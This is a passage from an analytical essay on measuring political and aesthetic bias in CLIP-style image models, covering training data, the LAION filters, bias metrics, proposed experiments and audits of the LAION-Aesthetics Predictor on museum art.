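Averaging ratings can also hide important disagreements between groups of raters. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults to build a model that predicts which groups will view an image more favourably. The model predicted more favourable ratings from Republicans and conservatives for protest images that an earlier study had scored as more violent. Sirotkina measured whether people viewed images favourably, not whether they considered them political, but groups may also disagree about the latter. Researchers should therefore publish raters' backgrounds with their ratings.

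Expertise may divide people about art as much as party does. Boisnard contrasts Dix and Russolo, whose politics an uninformed viewer would miss. This is easy to test by asking historians and other museum visitors to rate the works. Half of each group could see the picture with its title and artist, and the other half only the picture. If a model's scores match the first half's ratings more closely than the second half's, the model has probably learned something about the works' reputation.

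Boisnard points out that there is no correct political classification of a Vermeer, but this comparison doesn't need one. We can use the ratings to check whether the order on the axis resembles anyone's use of the word "political", and whose. If even the historians' ratings barely correlate with each other, there is no shared judgment for the axis to match, and a model's scores need a more modest name than "political engagement".

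With these results, a disagreement between two models becomes easier to interpret:

| Result | Likely meaning of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| One model fails the brightness check | There may be an error in the calculation, so the political scores should wait. |
| Both pass, but neither political axis follows the ratings better than unrelated axes do | There is no evidence that either model's order is about politics. |
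| Only one model's political axis follows the ratings | The axis probably doesn't work in the other model. |
| Both follow the ratings overall but differ on one group of works | The models may have different associations with that group. |

The last result would most strongly support Boisnard's reading of the masks. If SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP both followed the historians' ratings for the other 288 pictures, a meaningless axis would be an unlikely explanation for the disagreement about the 15 masks. The background of the photographs could still explain it, because an axis that works well on paintings can respond to something else in a photograph of an object.

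## Finding what causes a difference between models

Two models can pass all these checks and still disagree about the African masks. Boisnard suggests the difference comes from the captions each model was trained on, but did not search any captions. Others can check this only as far as the three developers have disclosed their training data.

### What each model learned from

OpenAI never released WebImageText, the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train its CLIP. Boisnard describes the selection criteria as undisclosed, but Radford and colleagues explained the main one. They kept pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects wouldn't crowd out rare ones. The queries began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They added word pairs that often occur together, the titles of frequently searched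 Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet. Wikipedia therefore shaped what OpenAI looked for, but it isn't the museum writing that the label "institutional" suggests.

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the collection that includes LAION-2B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took images that had alt-text, the description in a page's code that screen readers use. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to remove pairs whose image and text did not match well. LAION published the links and captions but not the images.

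Google disclosed the size of WebLI when it introduced the dataset in *PaLI* (2022), a paper on a model that answers questions about images. The datasheet lists 9,624,017,440 instances, or about 260 terabytes, and the paper also gives the number of languages (109), the collection period (2021–2022) and several filters. Boisnard's statement that the "exact size and composition have not been disclosed" is therefore wrong about the size, but closer to the truth about the composition. Google doesn't share the image-text pairs, so nobody outside the company can count how often African masks appear or read their captions.

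*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) also describes WebLI as 10 billion pairs in 109 languages and names it as SigLIP's training data. But Zhai and colleagues trained the standard SigLIP models on only the English pairs, so the full figure overstates the size of their training data.

| | WebImageText | LAION-2B | WebLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the comparison | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
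| Size | 400 million pairs | 2.32 billion pairs | 9.6 billion images with texts |
| Languages | English | English | 109 (SigLIP: English only) |
| Main selection | 500,000 queries | Similarity in OpenAI's CLIP | Filters for adult content, personal data and image shape |
| Public | Method only | Links and captions | Datasheet only |

### How OpenAI's CLIP shaped LAION

Schuhmann and colleagues used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and discarded pairs below 0.28 for English or 0.26 for other languages. This removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates. Boisnard calls the filter minimal and treats OpenCLIP's associations as an accidental inheritance from the uncurated web. But removing that many pairs is strong curation, even if no person looks at them.

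It also means that OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP are not independent. Suppose one website captions a mask "carved wooden African mask" and another captions a similar mask "a symbol of resistance to colonial rule". If OpenAI's model gives the first image-caption pair a similarity of 0.31 and the second 0.19, OpenCLIP trains only on the first. When both models score masks as not political, the match is partly due to OpenAI's model having been used to select OpenCLIP's training data.

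The published mask scores suggest that this could matter. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that keeping the best-matching 30% of a large web collection takes a cut-off of 0.281 in ViT-B/32 or 0.243 in ViT-L/14, the version used to score the masks. None of the 15 masks has a cosine above 0.153 with "political engaged" or above 0.166 with "apolitical neutral", so abstract phrases of either kind would miss the cut-off as captions. But real captions usually mix description with interpretation, and the descriptive words may raise a pair's score above the cut-off.

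Hong and colleagues applied such a filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a collection of web image-text pairs made for research on training data. The filter kept 48% of pairs with English text, a higher share than for any other common language, and it kept pairs from non-Western country domains less often than those from Western ones. Among pictures with a single face, those that software labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after.

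This doesn't show that the filter removed African art in particular. When Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their similarity to reference photographs, the group matched to Black people had the highest pass rate. Pass rates also depend on the quality of websites' alt-text. To test this for masks, someone would have to compare the captions before and after filtering.

### Why three models are too few

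Training data are the most likely reason for a difference between OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, but the data's sources, filter and number of pairs all change together. SigLIP also uses a different loss and longer training. Its Large model was trained on 40 billion examples, counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion for OpenAI's CLIP (32 passes over 400 million pairs).

On the political axis, SigLIP's share is 55.4 percentage points above OpenCLIP's. The data could account for all of that, or for 30 points with the loss adding the other 25.4. Both versions predict exactly the same published percentages. (Part of the gap may also reflect offset and spread instead of a different order.)

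Models also differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers. Two runs with the same data and loss produce somewhat different models. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between them would also appear between two SigLIPs trained the same way.

Zhai and colleagues trained a version of the model on WebLI with CLIP's loss. Scoring the artworks with both this version and its SigLIP counterpart would isolate the effect of the loss, but this requires access to both models.

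### A comparison of 131 models

The other approach is to compare enough models that the factors don't always change together. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP-style models, covering 26 training datasets and 55 architectures. The study ran 26 embedding association tests on each model, which measure whether one group of items lies closer than another to pleasant words or pictures.

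The calculation builds on the axis score. For flowers and insects, each item w first gets a score s:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the pleasant items − mean cosine of w with the unpleasant items

This is an axis score with several examples at each pole. The effect size d then compares the groups:

d = (mean s of flowers − mean s of insects) / standard deviation of s over all flowers and insects

If two flowers score 0.05 and 0.03 and two insects score 0.01 and −0.01, the group means differ by 0.04. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.022, so d is about 1.8. With two groups of equal size, d can't exceed 2. Like the standardized group differences described earlier, d doesn't depend on a model's offset or scale. The same method could compare African and European masks, with political and apolitical phrases in place of the pleasant and unpleasant items.

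The average effect was 1.49 for musical instruments against weapons and 1.34 for flowers against insects. These tests resemble control axes, because nearly everyone finds flowers more pleasant than insects. The averages were much smaller for gender (0.36, with women closer to the pleasant items), race (0.25) and age (0.01).

Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how the effect size changed with the dataset, its size, the model's architecture and its number of parameters. They grouped the datasets into families and compared each with CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers had replaced people's names with a placeholder.

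| Training data | Effect size relative to CC12M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN (pairs chosen by a neural network trained to filter) | +0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| WebLI | +0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| OpenAI's WebImageText | +0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | +0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |

The dataset was the strongest predictor. No architecture family had a significant effect at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01, and neither did model size or dataset size. The test of architecture was fairly narrow, though, because most of the encoders were transformers and only 17 models had a convolutional image encoder.

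This supports looking at data first, but not a large difference between the three datasets in Boisnard's comparison. Their coefficients lie within 0.054 of one another, and the clearest contrasts are with CC12M, which has the lowest coefficient, and DFN, which has the highest. Opposite differences on particular tests could still cancel out in the average over 26. The regression has no term for the loss, and the WebLI models are SigLIP models, so the WebLI coefficient combines the effects of Google's data and the sigmoid loss. Boisnard's comparison has the same problem.

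Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for better performance tends to increase bias. DFN fits this conclusion well, since *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* lists one of its versions among the best datasets by average model performance. But 8 of the 26 tests involve flowers or weapons, and a larger effect on those tests may just mean that the model represents the items better. Across models, the effect for instruments and weapons correlated with performance on 35 tasks at 0.71 to 0.82. The correlation was mostly insignificant for race and age, and it was negative for gender in two of the four combinations of text and images. Rerunning the regression on the 18 tests about people would show how much of DFN's coefficient reflects social bias.

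All 26 tests measure pleasantness, and none involves art or politics. Five use only images, and the other 21 use English words, alone or with images. Even within one topic, results depended on the form of the test. European American names and terms were closer than African American ones to pleasant words, but the average effect reversed when photographs of people replaced the names and terms. We therefore can't use a result for names to infer how a model places photographs of people, let alone photographs of masks.

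### Tracing an association to captions

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, went a step further and compared associations in CLIP-style models with the captions those models had learned from. LAION-400M is an earlier LAION dataset, also filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. The method has four steps:

1. Use software to find the people in every image and label their perceived gender.
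2. For a word such as "sailor", collect the captions that contain it and whose images show only women or only men. The share showing women is the word's leaning in the data.
3. In a model trained on LAION-400M, subtract the word's mean cosine with pictures of men from its mean cosine with pictures of women, and divide by the standard deviation. This is the word's leaning in the model.
4. Compare the two leanings across all words.

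Across 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures of people the researchers used. A straight line therefore explained 57–71% of the variation between words. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models.

This is good evidence that captions shape associations, although the researchers did not change any captions to see whether a model changed as a result. The percentages describe variation across many words, so they don't mean that captions explain 60 or 70% of any one association.

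Two of the weaker results matter for art. The fit was worse for a second word list, probably because it included more general words, such as adjectives, that often appear in captions unrelated to people. "Political" is also that kind of word. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the words with images of non-white people, and African masks are likely to be much rarer.

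### Searching for "African mask" and "political"

Tracing the masks in a similar way would first require finding the right images. Searching captions for "African mask" would miss a picture captioned "Dan, Côte d'Ivoire, 19th century", so researchers should also search by image similarity, using a model that isn't part of the comparison. People would have to check a sample of the results, because "mask" also brings up face creams and Halloween costumes. LAION's links also stop working over time. Girrbach and colleagues recovered 90.7% of the pairs in September 2022, and a later attempt will probably recover fewer. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse images in it, so new work should use a version without those links.

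The search also needs more words than "political", such as "colonial", "protest", "resistance" and "restitution". Each word needs a manual check, because a "political mask" may well be a rubber caricature of a president. Girrbach and colleagues required at least 100 captions per word. If 0.6% of the captions for African masks contained one of these words, finding 100 such captions would take about 17,000 pictures of masks.

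The next step is a comparison with chance. In their audit of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, Taylor and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. If political words appear in 0.2% of all captions and 0.6% of those for African masks, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. The number of captions also matters. Among images that the predictor rated 6.5 or higher, the search terms for "white" and "Latino" both had a value of −0.95, but the first value was based on 9,617 captions and the second on 26.

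European masks and other African carvings should go through the same search. If political words are as common in captions for African stools as in those for African masks, the association applies to African objects in general. A model could also learn an association indirectly, picking up from some captions that masks go with "colonial" and from others that "colonial" goes with "political", even if no caption contains all three. Girrbach and colleagues left indirect associations to future work.

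Even a successful trace would only apply to models trained on the captions searched. A trace through LAION's captions could show whether OpenCLIP's placement of the masks follows them, but it would not explain SigLIP's scores, which are the surprising ones.

The explanation for the neon works is easier to test. Boisnard suggests that OpenAI's CLIP ranks them as bright because captions connect "neon" with light. OpenCLIP was trained on LAION's captions, and none of the neon works are among its ten brightest. If LAION's captions connect "neon" with light as often as OpenAI's do, that connection can't be the whole explanation.

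### An experiment with one architecture

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. *DataComp* (2023), the benchmark that introduced CommonPool, provides most of what this requires. It applies different filters to the same pool and trains models on the results, keeping the architecture and number of training examples fixed. One filter reproduces LAION-2B's, including the CLIP cut-off. Another, called basic, keeps English text and checks only caption length and image size. Comparing models trained on these two sets would show how filtering with OpenAI's CLIP affects where models place artworks. OpenCLIP distributes many of the benchmark's models, so a first comparison would need no training.

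The models must be good enough for their scores to be meaningful. With the LAION-2B filter, the benchmark's smallest model correctly classified only 3.1% of photographs on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. The next three sizes reached 23.0%, 55.3% and 75.5%. The model that reached 55.3%, which processes 1.28 billion examples during training, is a reasonable compromise between quality and cost.

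To separate data from loss, a researcher could train on both sets with both losses, using equally large random samples so that the number of pairs stays the same. Three runs of each combination, with different random starting points, make 12 models. The artworks, phrases and control axes should be fixed in advance. Suppose the effect size d for African against European masks on the political axis came out like this (the numbers are invented):

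| Training data | CLIP's loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered with OpenAI's CLIP | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Basic filter | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Changing the data would then move the masks by 0.8, and changing the loss would move them by 0.1. If repeated runs of the same combination differed by 0.3, the effect of the loss would be too small to distinguish from chance. The rank correlations for the whole collection need the same comparison. A correlation of 0.6 between datasets is much stronger evidence that the data matters if repeated runs correlate at 0.9 than if they correlate at 0.65.

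If the data do matter, the researcher next searches the captions, counts how often political words accompany African masks in each set, and predicts which models will place the masks closer to "political". The researcher then replaces those captions with plain descriptions such as "carved wooden mask" and trains again, which the LAION-400M study did not do. As a control, the researcher trains another model after making the same number of edits to captions of unrelated objects. If the masks move away from "political" only in the first model, the captions caused at least part of the association. If they barely move, indirect links or the look of the photographs become more likely explanations.

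None of this would reveal what is in WebLI, but Google could run the same caption search on its own data and publish the counts without releasing any images.

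## From a score to a claim of bias

If Google published those counts, and political words turned out to be common in WebLI's captions for African masks, we would have a good idea of where SigLIP's scores came from. But we still couldn't say whether the scores were biased without knowing what they should have been.

### What "bias" can mean

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* defines bias neutrally, as a deviation from a standard. An estimate that deviates from the true value in a population has a statistical bias, and a judgment that deviates from a moral norm has a moral bias. The same number can therefore be biased by one standard and not by another.

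Boisnard draws a similar distinction between statistical bias, a measurable departure from a reference distribution, and normative bias, a departure from an ethical or political norm. We can't claim that SigLIP is statistically biased without a reference figure to compare with its 59.4%. If art historians judged 30% of the works to be politically engaged, SigLIP's share would be 29.4 points too high by their standard, but nobody has collected such judgments. Singh and colleagues had an easier reference for their gender audit, which was equal average scores for men and women.

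A statistical departure doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives two examples of sorting people alphabetically. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname, but hired some of the teachers late. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also supervised a university exam in a hall for students with names at the end of the alphabet. Of about 80 students there whose names began with Z, all but one were Asian. The sorting did them no harm, because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

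By this reasoning, a mask's place on a political axis matters morally once something depends on it. If a museum's search for "political art" returned mostly African masks, visitors might come to see African art as political and European art as simply art. Boisnard similarly argues that a model's classifications lead users to a political reading, even though the model itself doesn't interpret anything. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it on users.

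Philosophers disagree about whether the word "bias" has a neutral sense. Thomas Kelly, who treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, also allows a sense that implies no criticism. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against adding that sense. A review of Kelly's book *Bias* discusses a difficulty with his definition. People who keep making the same mistake in logic depart systematically from its rules, but we wouldn't call them biased for that. Similarly, a model that misjudges the brightness of every neon sign may be inaccurate about neon signs without being biased.

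### Can a difference between models be a bias?

Boisnard presents "emergent bias" as neither statistical nor normative. There is no right answer for a Vermeer, and Boisnard points out that there is also no consensus about political engagement in art that could serve as a norm. Boisnard infers from the differences between the three models that each has its own way of making some things stand out, which neither the designers' intentions nor the raw statistics of the training data can explain.

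(The term already had another meaning. As Stinson recounts, Friedman and Nissenbaum used "emergent bias" in 1996 for bias that arises when people use a finished system, for example when its written instructions reach people who can't read. Boisnard's version arises during training.)

Disagreement between two models shows that at least one of them is wrong only if the question has a right answer. Otherwise, it shows only that they differ. Two models can disagree about a Vermeer without either being biased, just as two critics can.

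A comparison between models can also miss a bias that they share. Here are four imaginary models, with the average position of two groups of masks on a political axis (100 is the most political):

| | African masks | European masks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 80 | 40 |
| Model D | 80 | 40 |

Models A and B differ by 30 places on both groups, but neither separates African from European masks. C and D agree perfectly, and both place African masks far above European ones. Looking for differences between models would flag A and B but not C and D, although most people would be more worried about C and D. In Boisnard's results, all three models place more than 70% of the works on the side of subversion, so if that is a bias, comparing the models won't reveal it.

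A better argument appeals to consistency. If a model ranks a non-European mask as more political than a European mask that is similar in every politically relevant way, we can object without knowing how political either mask is. Boisnard moves towards this argument by suggesting that SigLIP treats non-Western art as inherently political and Western art as neutral by default. If so, SigLIP violates the familiar norm that like cases should be treated alike. The bias would then be normative, and "emergent" would describe how the researcher noticed it.

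The published scores don't yet establish such a contrast. Half of the ten works that SigLIP scores as most political are by Picasso and Meidner, so it doesn't score all Western art as neutral. Some differences between groups may also be justified. In parts of West Africa, masked figures settled disputes and enforced laws, so a high political score might be appropriate for some masks, whatever produced it.

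It is also unclear which result would count as unbiased. Boisnard associates SigLIP's high scores for masks with colonial thinking because they reduce African art to politics. But a critic could also say that OpenAI's CLIP, which places all 15 masks on the apolitical side, treats objects with a colonial history as decoration. If both high and low scores count as evidence of bias, the test cannot show that a model is unbiased. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which result would count as unbiased, for example equal average ranks for African and European masks with similar functions.

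The best defence of Boisnard's approach is that most people who search a collection see the results of only one model. If another model would have classed different works as political, the results don't depend only on the art. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks these models are neutral, and it matters to a museum choosing between two models even if neither is wrong. The defence applies only to differences in how the models order the art, not to differences in offset. But it shows that the result depends on the model, and "model dependence" would be a clearer name for that than "bias".

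Boisnard also gives two accounts of whether people could correct an emergent bias. In one passage, such biases are contained in the model's weights and training data, so people could in principle anticipate or correct them, though this would take more resources than are now available. In another, correcting them requires transforming the architecture. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Boisnard's explanation of the masks. If captions linked the masks to politics, training the same architecture on different captions should weaken the link. Boisnard could reply that the link comes from countless combinations of captions that nobody can trace individually. That would make it hard to predict, but it wouldn't mean that the architecture causes it.

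### Studying a collection and a model at once

Impett and Offert argue that any study of images with a model like CLIP is also a study of the model. In their map of Paris, for example, the most "Los Angeles" parts of the city were on its outskirts, and the most "dystopian" picture showed the inside of a laser tag venue. Because they had sampled the city evenly, they could learn something about CLIP from the uneven scores for "Paris".

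Museum collections are harder to work with because nobody sampled them evenly. In the comparison of "naked" and "nude", for example, the unclothed men are mostly sculptures, so CLIP could be responding to either gender or medium.

We can't tell from a single score how much comes from the artwork and how much from the model. If the two parts simply add, an axis score of 0.05 could be 0.04 from the artwork and 0.01 from the model, or the reverse. Averaging over several models reduces the effects specific to each one but keeps the effects they share. These models all learned from web captions, so the average still mixes the art with the way people write about art online.

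The same calculation scored Lefebvre's odalisque as "nude" and the Aphrodite of Knidos as "naked", but researchers may attribute the first result to the painting because it seems right and dismiss the second as a quirk of CLIP. To tell whether a result reflects the art or the model, they need evidence from outside the model, such as catalogue records or human ratings.

In *Disentangling Bias*, a conference talk, Charlesworth and Schaerf (2026) study this problem using late 19th-century landscape paintings from Japan, China and the UK. They describe the biases that models introduce as highly variable and hard to predict. They also ask how the relationships between artworks shift as a model trains. This is useful because the paintings stay the same, so any shift must come from the model. However, the shift doesn't show which stage of training represents the paintings best.

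In *Vector Media* (2026), Impett and Offert argue that critics should study vector spaces as well as datasets. They use the term "neural exchange value" for the value a cultural object gains from working as a vector, regardless of its meaning or context. For example, a mask and a Vermeer become comparable once each is a list of 768 numbers, whether or not the comparison makes sense.

Other scholars doubt that such comparisons help art history at all. Claire Bishop, whom Impett and Offert cite, complained in 2018 that the weight of data flattens theoretical problems. The political axis is open to this criticism because state propaganda, a painting that a government banned, and a still life that an army looted are political in different ways that one number can't express. It is reasonable to use scores to find works for a historian to examine more closely, but that doesn't justify claiming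 that 59.4% of a collection is political.

Amanda Wasielewski's chapter in *Critical Digital Art History* covers how art datasets and generative AI revive the Western canon. In November 2023, Eva Cetinić began a four-year project at the University of Zurich, *The Canon of Latent Spaces*, to study what the canon of these models is and how to explore it systematically.

Impett and Offert used CLIP to search for "Las Meninas" in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, which doesn't own Velázquez's painting. The results included Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas* and two photographs that also play with who is looking at whom. CLIP had evidently learned enough about this famous painting for its title to work as a search term, but an anonymous mask has no such title.

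### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor at the Metropolitan Museum

A model's canon has wider consequences when developers use its scores to choose training data. LAION did this with its Aesthetics Predictor, which uses an image's CLIP embedding to estimate how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. The predictor learned from human ratings instead of using a pair of opposing phrases.

Taylor and colleagues describe the predictor as a small network with linear layers. If there is nothing nonlinear between the layers, they reduce to a single weighted sum:

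score = w · image + b

Here w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The formula resembles an axis score, with w in place of the arrow between two texts. A leaning can therefore come from CLIP's embeddings, as on a text axis, but also from the raters, the images they rated, and the cut-off a developer applies afterwards.

The audit by Taylor and colleagues gave these results for nine of the Metropolitan Museum's 19 departments:

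| Department | Median score | Share at 6 or higher | Images at 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
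| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

The 177 images that reached 6.5 include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. None of the 177 is an African or Islamic work. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's scores reflect Western taste, and call this an "imperial gaze".

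The medium of the works explains much of this pattern. The median score for European sculpture and decorative arts is only 0.01 higher than that for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. If images from the latter department reached 6 as often as those from European sculpture and decorative arts, we would expect about two to do so, with about a 14% chance that none would. Images of Islamic art reached 6 more than three times as often as those of European sculpture and decorative arts, perhaps because they include manuscript paintings. Eleven departments had no image that reached 6.5, including the two that hold mostly medieval European art.

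The zero for African art is therefore weak evidence that the predictor responds to a work's origin. The results are much stronger evidence that it ranks pictures above objects. That can still put African art at a disadvantage, because much of the African art in museums consists of objects. A preference for pictures would then affect one group more than others without referring to any group, as alphabetical order did in the Toronto schools.

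Taylor and colleagues point out that the museum's practice of putting Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania in one department goes back to the colonial idea of "primitive art". Their audit uses this grouping, so its results reflect how the museum organizes its collection as well as how the model behaves.

They explain the high scores of Japanese prints by the long Western fascination with Japanese art. This is possible, but an explanation that attributes both low and high scores for non-Western art to Western taste is hard to test. The prints are also flat pictures, many of them landscapes, which the predictor seems to favour anyway. It would help to compare them with landscapes from traditions that Western collectors cared less about.

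### Realism and two painters of Paris

The WikiArt images in the audit are mostly by Western artists, so regional differences matter less here, and it is easier to see that the predictor scores some styles higher than others. Of the Realist works, 5.9% scored 6.5 or higher, compared with 0.5% of the Cubist works and none of the 2,782 Abstract Expressionist works. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479 did.

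Cityscapes did best among the subjects, with 11.7% scoring 6.5 or higher, compared with 4.9% of portraits and 3.8% of landscapes. But two painters who specialized in Paris street scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, may account for this lead. Of their 384 works, 376 scored 6.5 or higher. If WikiArt lists all of these as cityscapes, the share for the remaining cityscapes is 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

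According to the audit, "photorealism" is a better description of what the predictor measures than "aesthetic quality". That fits the WikiArt results, but a third of the museum's top images are woodblock prints, which don't look much like photographs. "Flat pictures of recognizable places and people" might be a closer description.

Taylor and colleagues object to using a measure of photorealism to judge how good images are, though they don't consider the measure harmful in itself. A low score for a mask isn't a mistake as a measure of photorealism, but treating it as a measure of quality makes it a judgment about African art that someone ought to justify.

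### Whose ratings the predictor learned from

To find out how the predictor came about, Taylor and colleagues studied its code, its datasets, and a video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, that they found through LAION's chat server. The ratings came from three sources:

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of a photography contest website | 201 |
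| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

About 60% of the images are therefore contest photographs from an English-language site between 2002 and 2012. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, the participants probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste leans towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Schuhmann chose the network by looking at its results and chose the mix of datasets by personal taste.

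The ratings don't all measure the same thing. Contest members judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, while the other two groups rated images without a theme. Photographs in contests about unpleasant emotions such as fear tended to get lower ratings. The predictor's training data included the average ratings but not the themes, so it may give a frightening picture a lower score because of its subject.

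This history makes a preference for realistic pictures unsurprising, but it doesn't show which part of the process caused the preference. Because the predictor is small, researchers could train a separate version on each of the three datasets with little compute and score the museum's images again. If all three versions ranked objects below paintings, the taste of contest photographers couldn't be the whole explanation, and CLIP's embeddings would be a more likely source.

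### What the filter keeps

LAION used the predictor to publish several sets of images, ranging from about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 to about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Computer vision researchers often fine-tune image generators on the smallest set. They also use the predictor to grade generated pictures.

Which departments lose most of their images depends on the cut-off. At 4.5, more than half of the museum's images from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would pass, while more than half of its images of Greek and Roman art would fail. At 5, only four departments would keep more than half of their images: European Paintings, Photographs, Drawings and Prints, and the Robert Lehman Collection. The absence of African works at 6.5 is therefore weak evidence about a generator trained on the largest set.

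Being included in a dataset can be at least as harmful as being left out. Taylor and colleagues found that among images scoring 6.5 or higher, captions mentioning women were more common than expected, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. About 52% of these images came from 25 web domains, many of them sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. Developers can use the images to train generators that compete with those artists or that produce sexual images of women. Whether a statistical skew wrongs the people left out or the people included depends on how the images are used.

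It is hard to say how much the predictor shapes current image generators, because developers now disclose less about their training data.

### Does the predictor prefer some faces?

In August 2026, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* reported tests of the same predictor and three other scorers on faces instead of art. The tests used 210 photographs of real people, with the skin made lighter or darker in steps and the rest of each picture unchanged. On average, the original photographs scored higher than both the lightened and the darkened versions. If the predictor preferred light skin, its score should have risen as the skin got lighter.

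A control experiment changed the lightness of everything except the skin by the same amount. The score dropped 0.81 times as much as when the skin was changed (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19), so the two drops may well have been the same size. Blurring the picture lowered the score about six times as much as changing the skin did. The predictor therefore seems to give altered photographs lower scores, whichever part is changed. Scores also leaned slightly towards lighter skin, and this effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

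This is compatible with the museum audit because the face experiment compares each photograph only with altered versions of itself, so it can't detect a constant difference between people. Suppose one person's photograph scores 5.6 and another's 5.1, and changing the skin lowers each by 0.07. The results would show two equal drops but not the gap of 0.5. The paper's title claims more than this design can support, although the text is more careful and explicitly leaves open Taylor and colleagues' findings about culture and captions.

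*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* treats the audit's "photorealism" finding as independent support for its own conclusion, but the finding supports it only loosely. A penalty for altered pictures can't explain why the museum's photographs of objects score low, since an unedited photograph of a mask is faithful to its original.

The paper also describes a 2026 audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues that compared matched sets of images showing people of different races and genders. Two scorers, ImageReward and HPS, consistently ranked White people highest. This result is compatible with the face experiment too, because neither scorer is the LAION predictor and race involves far more than skin lightness.

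On 54 AI-generated faces, the experiment found that the LAION predictor had a strong preference for darker skin, 6.5 times as large as its preference for lighter skin on real faces. Generated art could also give different results from real art. A researcher who can't find enough European masks to match the African ones would therefore need to check that generated and real masks give the same result before using generated ones to fill the gap.
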